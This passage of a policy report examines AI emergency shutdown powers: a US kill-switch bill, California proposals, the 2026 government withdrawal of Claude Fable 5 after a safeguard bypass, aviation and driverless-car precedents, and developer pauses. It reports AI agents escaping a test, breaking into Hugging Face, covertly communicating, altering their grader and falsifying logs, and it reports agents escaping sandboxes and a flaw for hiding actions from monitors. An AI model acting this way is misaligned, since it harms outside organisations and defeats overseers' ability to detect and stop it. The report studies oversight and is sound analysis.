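- suspending particular accounts, users or patterns of use
- shutting the system down

The bill also lists milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its capabilities or moving customers to an earlier version. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* presents the ability to take some of these measures as a requirement for companies. Under the bill, the Secretary only has to consider whether to require them, along with the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

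The Secretary can issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
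- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Only the second kind requires any harm, and the benefits agent's mistakes would cause far less than it requires. Misreading a bank statement would not be loss of control either, because the agent would still be pursuing its intended goal. A national kill switch for frontier models does not replace the agency's own power to suspend its agent.

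Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order must be proportionate to the incident, so it could start with suspending a single account. The company carries out the order, and Anadolu Agency reports that the department gets no direct access to the company's servers. The company must also preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its operating records, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it has complied. The department then verifies compliance through an audit, inspection or other forensic review.

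A company that objects has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but must obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also challenge the order in a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for lifting it, so a public agency that depended on the model would not know what had to happen before it could use the model again.

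Fines can reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for breaches of the emergency provisions. The higher fine would ruin a company with revenue of $500 million a year, which takes in about $1.4 million a day. For a company with revenue of $50 billion a year, it would be about 15% of daily revenue, which might not be enough to make the company give up a profitable model quickly.

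### Why the bill may miss the breach that prompted it

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the breach began inside an internal test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Both facts could put the breach outside the bill's scope.

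A covered incident has to happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses, and the bill's definition requires a controlled environment. A government lawyer could argue that the agents left the controlled environment when they reached the open internet, so the attack was not part of the red-teaming. OpenAI could answer that "other structured testing" does not require a controlled environment and that the evaluation was still under way.

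The wording also leaves unclear whether unreleased models are covered. A company is covered only if it offers the technology to third parties and earns enough from it, and an unreleased model meets neither condition. The government might reply that OpenAI is covered because of the products it sells, and that its unreleased models then qualify based on the cost of their computing power alone.

Congress has a sensible reason to exempt tests. Evaluators want a model to show its worst behaviour where it can do no damage, and a company would have less reason to look for that behaviour if finding it risked a shutdown order. An exemption limited to behaviour that stays inside the test environment would keep this benefit while still allowing a shutdown order if the model escaped.

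Even then, an order would have come too late to stop this break-in. Perez notes that Hugging Face had halted the break-in before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. The Secretary could still have ordered OpenAI to suspend the agents or keep the evidence.

### California's second attempt

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of the training run, the model and every derivative under their control. Developers would also have had to specify in advance when they would order a shutdown and take into account the disruption it might cause to critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and SB 53 followed a year later as a compromise based on transparency.

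Newsom returned to the idea in September 2026, after the break-ins by AI agents that summer. His executive order gave officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to state law, but it did not impose a kill switch, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*.

The resulting recommendations would let state officials order an immediate emergency shutdown of a system they consider dangerous if the company refuses to contain it, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. SB 1047 would have given the state no comparable power over a running system.

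If the state can act only after a company refuses, a cooperative company has the chance to choose a less disruptive fix. This condition could also cause delays, because an official might need to decide whether a company that is still investigating, or that disputes the danger, has refused.

Other recommendations concern what officials would know before ordering a stop. Developers would have to show that they can shut down their models, and report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. The state would license auditors and could assign them to companies, so auditors would no longer depend on the companies they examine to rehire them. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. These measures relate to Perez's question of whose knowledge counts. The federal bill relies largely on the company's own reports and the Secretary's investigations for that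 knowledge.

### Where the proposals stand

At the start of December 2026, neither government had the new power. California's recommendations need legislation, and lawmakers can introduce bills when they return on 7 December. Any bill that passes will probably reach Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra.

The federal bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the "lame duck" session, before the new Congress takes over in January. If it doesn't pass by then, he will have to introduce it again. Its chances may then improve, because he joins the House Democratic leadership that month and his party will control both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, nevertheless expect that states may move faster than Congress.

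Congress could still limit what states do. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would impose federal duties on frontier developers and override some state laws. As introduced, it would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast. Many of California's recommendations cover those subjects. An emergency shutdown power is not on the bill's list and might survive, but California would have less information for deciding when to use it.

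The clause may change. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), an earlier draft would have overridden state laws on how developers build models, but the override would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a version that would override only state laws weaker than the federal law, but no bill text had appeared a week later. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November. Lieu has said he would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling.

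### Objections to a kill switch

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) argues that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. The federal bill is fairly clear about who would use it and lists what a company must be able to stop, but it is much less clear about when a stop would be justified. Agents often take steps nobody intended, so a prosecutor could read "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer" to cover anything from a failed software update to an attack on a power station. It is also unclear how an official would establish that a model had concealed an intention.

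The bill's supporters can reply that the order must be proportionate, so a trivial incident could justify only a mild measure. But the Secretary has to update the definitions of companies and systems, but not of incidents, so the meaning of "loss of control" might stay unsettled until a company challenged an order in court. Congress could narrow the definition by requiring a credible risk of serious harm, which would also allow the Secretary to act before the harm occurred.

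Broad triggers make misuse easier. A Secretary who wanted to punish a company for its politics, or help a competitor, could declare a minor incident a loss of control and then reject the company's request for reconsideration by not answering it. The Secretary must consult two other officials and report to Congress, which makes this harder to do quietly, and the appeals court offers an independent check. However, a company may lose many of its customers during 60 days without a product.

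The main reply is that the government can already stop AI systems by using laws written for other purposes, which may have fewer safeguards. Anthropic objected to the June directive but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair process set by statute. Perez proposes that officials issuing an emergency order give their reasons, set the conditions for reopening, and specify who may certify that the company has met them. The order would expire after a short period unless officials showed again that it was necessary. These additions would make the federal bill considerably harder to abuse.

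American companies could also challenge a shutdown order on free speech grounds. Because much of what a model produces is text, a company might argue that the order is a prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech that no court has yet found unlawful. American courts rarely accept such bans. The argument is strongest against a complete shutdown of a chatbot used by millions. It is much weaker against an order to cut an agent's access to a payments system, because that order restricts what the agent does and leaves people free to read what the model writes. Officials would therefore face less legal risk if they chose the narrowest effective measure.

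Finally, a kill switch may give agencies a false sense of safety if they buy a system more readily because someone can turn it off. Moran defends the bill in *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue* as a way of "making sure humans keep the capability to control the technology we build". But the bill guarantees a check on whether a shutdown worked only after the Secretary has ordered one, so a company could go years without proving that its switch works. California's proposed demonstrations would reveal a switch that failed, but they might not show what happens to customers. The benefits agency would need its own test to find out whether its queued payments stop when the model does.

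## Cases in which a government stopped a system

The American bills on emergency shutdowns have not become law, but the US government has already used export controls to force a frontier model off the market. In another case, it only asked for a delay. Aircraft and driverless car regulators, including the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), have stopped automated systems under standing powers. Their cases suggest what AI oversight lacked in 2026.

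| Case | Who acted | Evidence | What stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | US Commerce Department | A reported way past Fable 5's safeguards | Both models, for all users | Access returned in steps over 19 days |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | OpenAI, at the government's request | Cybersecurity concerns | General release | General release about two weeks later |
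| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | FAA, after other regulators | Two crashes that killed 346 people | Passenger flights | US approval to fly after 20 months |
| Pony.ai, 2021 | California DMV | A crash without injuries | Driverless testing | Loss of its other testing permit in 2022 |
| Cruise, 2023 | California DMV | A pedestrian's injuries and misleading safety information | Driverless testing and service | No return to driverless service |
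| Waymo, 2026 | California DMV | Cars entering closed construction zones | Freeway driving | Still off freeways in late November |

### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with safeguards that block requests related to cyberattacks. Anthropic had said that models of this class were too good at hacking for general release, so the safety of the public version depended on those safeguards.

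Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past some of them and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive then mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

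Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m. On Axios' timeline, the 90-minute deadline passed before there was any written order, although some later accounts describe the 90 minutes as the time Anthropic had to obey the letter.

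Lutnick wrote that, "until further notice", Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. He threatened civil and criminal penalties and explained how to apply for a licence, but gave no reason for the restriction, according to *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in Business Standard.

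The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes this as recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The company's other models stayed available, so a customer that had already tested its agent on one of them could have switched to it.

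The government has not published the directive, but Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes. The evidence behind the letter is not public.

### Using export law to stop a model

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department has regularly used such letters to restrict semiconductor sales to China, according to Just Security.

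Lutnick relied on one provision that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and another that allows a licence requirement when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for using that concern to restrict every foreign person.

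It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer but not the model's weights or code. The department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export if it transferred no technology or source code. Congress is considering a bill that would extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the existing law does not cover it.

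The department could reply that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities by training their own model on its answers, a technique called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that this reply is unconvincing, because engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet showing the finished program to a foreigner in the United States doesn't count as an export under the export rules.

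No court has settled the question. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to cancel the directive (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

### The dispute over the evidence

Unnamed officials gave most of the government's reasons. One told Axios that no other model reached Mythos's level, and that developers of any model that did would have to go through the administration so that the government could strengthen its own defences first. A source familiar with the government's thinking said that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated when it could have fixed the problem or paused access. A senior White House official told Politico, as quoted by IAPP, that export controls were "a last resort after begging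 them for hours to work with us".

Officials had other reasons to distrust Anthropic. They had approved a list of 111 organisations that could use an earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. Some reports identified it as SK Telecom, which denied any such link. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations, according to Fortune (2026). Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, also report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The bypass may therefore have been only part of the reason for the directive.

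Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only minor, known software flaws. In its tests, weaker models found the same flaws. The most worrying result in Amazon's report was a demonstration of how to exploit one of them, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could produce it too. The government had helped test the safeguards before launch and, according to a source close to the company, had not objected to the release. Anthropic added that if a narrow bypass justified a recall, no developer could release a new frontier model.

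Some outside experts agreed. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the report's contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Anthropic tested what this bypass gave an attacker, which was apparently very little. Officials could reasonably have worried that if one team got past the safeguards within days, another might get further. But Anthropic had said at launch that people would find narrow bypasses, so the government needed to explain why the first one changed its mind.

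Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later examined both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). This is the company's summary of a government test, but if it is accurate, the department withdrew a model whose safeguards its own experts rated highly.

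### Getting the models back

By Tuesday 16 June, talks had stalled. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible with current methods. Two days later, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask what criteria he would use to restore access, who would decide, and whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem first (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

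Reddie (2026) reported in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 on 26 June, after deciding that appropriate safeguards were in place. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic, but Fable 5 remained under the full restriction. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June after a review. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

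Before the return, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported bypass technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also interrupts harmless programming work more often. Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. These promises were probably the more important concession, because a classifier for one bypass could not have reassured officials if they feared others.

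Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that he set no criteria for this and guaranteed no notice, hearing or appeal. The firm represented Legion LegalTech, so it is not neutral, but the House members had raised much the same concerns. In October, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reported that a senior official on the White House's AI task force expected the government to use export controls again against a company that did not "cooperate".

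### A delay without an order

The government also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. On 26 June, after showing officials what the new models could do, OpenAI released them only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It released them generally on about 9 July.

No law required OpenAI to wait. Perez traces the government's influence to voluntary agreements that began in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. He says OpenAI complied under protest, although the company publicly called the limited release a "short-term step" and the best route to wider availability.

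A request can be less disruptive than an order. OpenAI's partners could use the new models while everyone else waited, and no existing customer lost a service. But a request gives a company and its customers no order to appeal. It is also unclear how voluntary OpenAI's delay was, because the government had forced a competitor's models offline two weeks earlier. One person familiar with that directive had already told Axios that it amounted to a licensing regime, because companies would not dare to defy the White House.

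### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had flight-control software that could repeatedly push the aircraft's nose down when a sensor gave a wrong reading. A Lion Air MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed shortly after take-off, killing 157.

China's regulator grounded the aircraft the next day, and the European Union's followed on 12 March. The FAA said that day that it saw no basis for a grounding, but it grounded the aircraft on 13 March, after satellite tracking data and evidence from the wreckage showed similarities between the two crashes. American law allowed the FAA to issue an emergency order with immediate effect, and gave anyone with a substantial interest 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review it.

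In August 2020, the FAA proposed conditions for a return to service and invited public comments. It lifted the grounding that November. Airlines had to install new software, change some wiring and test each aircraft before it carried passengers again, and pilots needed new training, including time in a simulator. Regulators elsewhere made their own decisions, some much later.

The FAA had clear authority to ground the Boeing 737 MAX and a long record of crash investigations, but it acted more slowly than regulators in countries that had not designed or first approved the aircraft. Because several regulators had the power to ground the MAX, some countries stopped it from flying while the FAA hesitated.

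### Driverless cars in California

California's DMV issues permits to driverless-car companies in stages. A company must test its cars with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply for a permit to deploy them. Under rules approved in April 2026, it must complete 50,000 miles of testing in each phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). California State Assembly figures from 2026 show that 36 companies had a permit to test with a driver, but only six had ever received one for driverless testing and three for driverless deployment.

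Pony.ai received its driverless testing permit in May 2021. That autumn, one of its cars crashed in Fremont without injuring anyone or involving another vehicle, and the DMV suspended the permit, according to a report carried by techyes (2021). The company could still test with safety drivers until May 2022, when the DMV revoked its permit to do so because of problems with the drivers' driving records, as techyes later reported.

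In October 2023, another car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Three weeks later, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment with immediate effect. It found the vehicles unsafe and said the company had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said Cruise had not initially shown it the footage of the dragging, but Cruise disputed this.

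When the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, it told the company the steps required to apply for reinstatement and left in place its permit for testing with a safety driver (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*). Cruise never resumed its driverless service, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The DMV most recently used its power against Waymo. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction area on a freeway. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. On 11 November, the DMV changed Waymo's permit to bar its driverless cars from freeways, calling their repeated entry into construction zones "an imminent hazard to public safety". The restriction will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem, according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi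 rides on US freeways*. Waymo's cars can still use city streets. The company also stopped freeway rides in other states, where the DMV has no authority.

Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was Waymo's second halt to freeway rides in California in 2026. Earlier in the year, the company recalled its cars because they could enter freeway construction zones at speed. It resumed freeway service in the summer after identifying what it called "an area of improvement", according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. The November incidents suggest that this fix was not enough, so the DMV has good reason to ask for proof this time.

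### What a standing regime adds

Driverless car companies in California knew before they started that the DMV could suspend them, and on what grounds. Some of those grounds are broad. In the Cruise case, the DMV cited a rule that applies when it finds a manufacturer's vehicles "not safe for the public's operation", as quoted in CBS News' *California DMV suspends permits for Cruise driverless robotaxis*. A company can still argue that its vehicles don't meet that description, whereas Anthropic had no published standard to argue against. The DMV also consulted the public three times on its 2026 rules, according to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*.

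The commerce department could argue that it had no time to write rules for a new danger, and that publishing evidence of a bypass would help attackers. The second argument would justify keeping the technique secret, but not the criteria for stopping a system. Anthropic and several other companies are drafting a scale that could supply some of those criteria. It would score a bypass on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone could use it and how easily others could find it. The companies have an interest in low scores, and a government would still have to decide what score justified a recall.

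A permit system also creates a record as companies move through it. California's permit holders logged more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, nearly half of them without a driver. The DMV can compare a new incident with this record, although the Cruise case shows that the agency still depends partly on what companies disclose. In June 2026, the public record consisted mostly of Anthropic's account and anonymous briefings.

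Legion LegalTech sued over the June directive, so the Cato Institute goes too far when it warns that a company punished in future could not go to court because the government does not have to publish its reasons. But the controls ended a week after Legion LegalTech filed, before any judge had ruled. A 60-day appeal like the one in aviation law would also be of little use against such a short suspension, so an emergency power over AI would need a review that finishes within days.

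The DMV's conditions for reopening can also be criticized, because the DMV alone decides whether a company has met them "to the department's satisfaction". But Cruise received its list of steps on the day of the suspension, while Anthropic had to negotiate with officials to find out what would satisfy them.

Because California grants permits in steps, the DMV can also return a company to an earlier step. It could return Pony.ai and Cruise to testing with safety drivers, and Waymo to city streets. Lutnick could have set a similar limit in his first letter, because Anthropic already had a list of partners for Mythos 5. He allowed some of them back two weeks later. The only way to divide access to Fable 5 was by nationality, which Anthropic could not do.

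### Feasibility and harm prevented

The June directive showed that a government can get a frontier model withdrawn worldwide within five hours of a written order. This was possible because a single company controlled access to the model and chose to obey. A government could not recall a model in the same way once people had downloaded its weights. No frontier developer has yet refused such an order, so nobody knows how long enforcement would take.

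It is much harder to say whether the directive prevented any harm. Fable 5 had been public for three days, and Anthropic knew of no harmful use of the bypass. An attacker who wanted the results in Amazon's report could apparently have got them from a weaker model. Meanwhile, the organisations using Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws in their software lost access to it for two weeks. The directive could have made cyberattacks slightly less or slightly more likely, and there is no data to show which.

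The same problem applies to Waymo. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, said after the ban that the data show driverless cars to be safer than human drivers. If they are also safer on freeways, some passengers who switch to ordinary taxis will be at greater risk. But average crash rates don't measure the danger the cars posed to workers in closed lanes, which was the reason for the ban.

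Aviation regulators can estimate how much harm a stop would prevent because they know how many aircraft are flying and how often parts fail. After the Lion Air crash, FAA analysts calculated that the 737 MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody corrected the software. The FAA warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, which was not ready when the Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed.

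## Cases in which developers stopped themselves

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, each promised to publish a safety framework describing which severe risks it considered intolerable. They also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, according to FE News' *Historic first as companies across the globe agree safety commitments*.

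Nobody can check a developer's promise to halt unless the thresholds are clear. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, found that developers' safety frameworks set "tripwire" capabilities, some of which would trigger a halt, but often defined them loosely. Anthropic had not yet specified which capabilities would put a model in its fourth safety level, although it expected to reach that level within two years. xAI had named the tests it would use, but not the scores that would trigger a response.

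Her own proposal for a government-run AI project sets the threshold for reporting a capability well below the threshold for pausing, so that leaders learn of a danger while they still have time to act. Both leaders and technical staff could call an emergency pause.

### Coordinated pausing

A company that stops alone may find that a competitor builds the same dangerous model a few months later. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), propose a scheme in which one company's bad test result stops the others too:

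1. Developers or outside examiners test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software flaws or designing biological weapons.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones. It also restricts access to similar models already in use and stops publishing related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
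4. During the pause, the developer contains the model, works out why it failed and makes it safer.
5. Developers resume only when they have reached agreed safety thresholds.

The scheme comes in four versions. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or agree in advance to pause together. They could also hire the same auditor, who would tell all of them when one developer's model failed a test. In the fourth version, the law would require both the tests and the pause.

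Alaga and Schuett don't specify how dangerous a model must be to trigger a pause. They want the threshold to be high because a pause is so disruptive, but if it is too high, developers won't pause for some dangerous models. They also don't define which models count as "similar". Under a narrow definition, competitors could continue with nearly identical systems, while a broad one might halt much of the industry because of one company's failure. In a survey they cite, 93% of 51 experts agreed that developers should pause after finding "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". This is strong support for the principle, but the experts may have had very different thresholds in mind.

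A company also can't easily verify that a competitor has stopped a training run, and by default nobody checks. Alaga and Schuett suggest protecting whistleblowers, or giving an outside body the right to read documents, interview employees and attend meetings.

The scheme could also break antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors. A joint decision to withhold products can look like a cartel restricting supply, even if the companies' motive is safety. Alaga and Schuett think a third party could avoid some of these concerns. For example, a shared auditor could contract separately with each developer and report a failed test to the others, so the developers wouldn't have to negotiate with one another. A court might still treat this as an agreement between competitors, so a legal duty to pause would be safer for the companies.

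### Anthropic drops its pledge

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Its Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor reported the change under the headline *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and the publication Transformer called it *The end of voluntary pauses*. The policy also relies more on published risk reports and safety plans.

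The argument for the change is that the public gains nothing if a careful company stops while less careful ones continue. But companies in a close race rarely have a significant lead, so the exception could apply most of the time. Anthropic would also be judging its own lead. The change came less than five months before the industry's most serious known incident.

### Who could have stopped the Hugging Face break-in

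In the July test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to Perez.

| Date in 2026 | Who | What they knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| May | OpenAI engineers | Saw some unauthorised traffic but did not understand its wider significance |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face | Came under attack and stopped it without knowing its source |
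| 16 July | Hugging Face | Announced the break-in |
| 20 July | OpenAI | Traced the break-in to its own agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Told the public |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Announced a pause in some training |

OpenAI had the authority and the technical means to halt its tests in May, but the engineers who saw the traffic needed about two months and an audit to recognise what it meant. An emergency stop button would have made little difference during that time, because nobody knew there was a reason to press it.

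According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI intervened at one point by rebuilding a service that the agents had been using and wiping their message board, but the agents built a new board within days of the tests restarting. The company had removed the board without establishing why the agents used it or whether they would build another. The tests therefore restarted without adequate reopening conditions, in the sense used for the benefits agency.

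Hugging Face's security team, by contrast, knew that an attack was under way, but it had no authority over the agents and didn't know whom to call. It could only defend its own systems, which turned out to be enough. A victim with weaker defences would have had to wait for OpenAI to notice. The UN's scientific panel on AI concluded that stopping this incident offers no assurance that people can keep control of more capable systems.

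During the incident, the agents also altered the program that graded them and falsified their activity logs, damaging the evidence that a decision to stop would rest on. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want a separate monitoring system, never the agent itself, to record what an agent does.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic's safeguards had therefore failed too, and it discovered this only by searching.

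### The pauses that followed

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. For two weeks, the company stopped some reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) used to prepare its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

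Anthropic announced on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The company itself chose what to stop.

OpenAI paused again after 20 September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time it stopped both training its most capable models and using them internally. The company said it would resume when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models*, so only OpenAI could say when it had met that condition.

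OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after an 11-day pause. Before the restart, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI then repaired the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It published this account on 23 October.

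This was a much better test than checking that the original configuration error was gone, because the agents found problems nobody knew about. But OpenAI itself designed the test, judged the result and decided it was good enough. It also concluded only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so a determined agent might still find a harder one.

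In a pilot review earlier in 2026, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research had already found serious weaknesses, including a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

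OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). This stop comes closest of any in 2026 to what the companies promised in Seoul, because the developer tested a model, disliked the result and withheld it before any outsider was hurt. It was also easier than the stops Alaga and Schuett have in mind, since no customer had the model yet.

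An agency that relied on OpenAI's existing products probably would not have noticed these pauses, which affected training, internal use and a future release. They therefore offer little evidence of how a developer would behave if safety required it to switch off a model that thousands of organisations were using.

### Three questions for a company that says it can stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues ask every developer to answer three questions in public:

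- Who inside the organisation can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
- Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do when they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

Each answer needs the evidence the authors require for institutional control: a named person, a date, a number and a stop that outsiders have seen work. A company that has never stopped anything can honestly say so. The authors also warn against treating the number of stops as a score, because frequent stops may mean either alert supervisors or poor work reaching them. They would rather know how many decisions changed after somebody objected.

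OpenAI's September pause meets part of this standard, because the company used its ability to stop and the dates are public. To meet the rest, it would have to name the person who ordered the pause and the person who approved the restart, and let outsiders observe the test.

People inside the company must also be able to object safely. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line and no one may punish them for it. In their scheme, a supervisor would know who had challenged a decision, but the public would not. OpenAI recently fired three employees who worked on safety, including its technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Whatever the reasons for the firings, other employees may now hesitate before challenging a training run.

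Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing such decisions, so they have an interest in companies adopting their ideas. They disclose this and say that governance theory explains the design of their measures but does not show that the measures will work.

### What embedded evaluators can do

Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to admit embedded evaluators since September. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started to give METR employee-like access. OpenAI followed on 16 November, naming four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

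Apollo Research will examine whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on them and whether anyone would detect it. Its team will stay at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Judging by NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the terms of outside evaluators' access differ considerably between OpenAI and Anthropic.

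| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Access | Roughly that of the company's own risk assessors | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and researchers |
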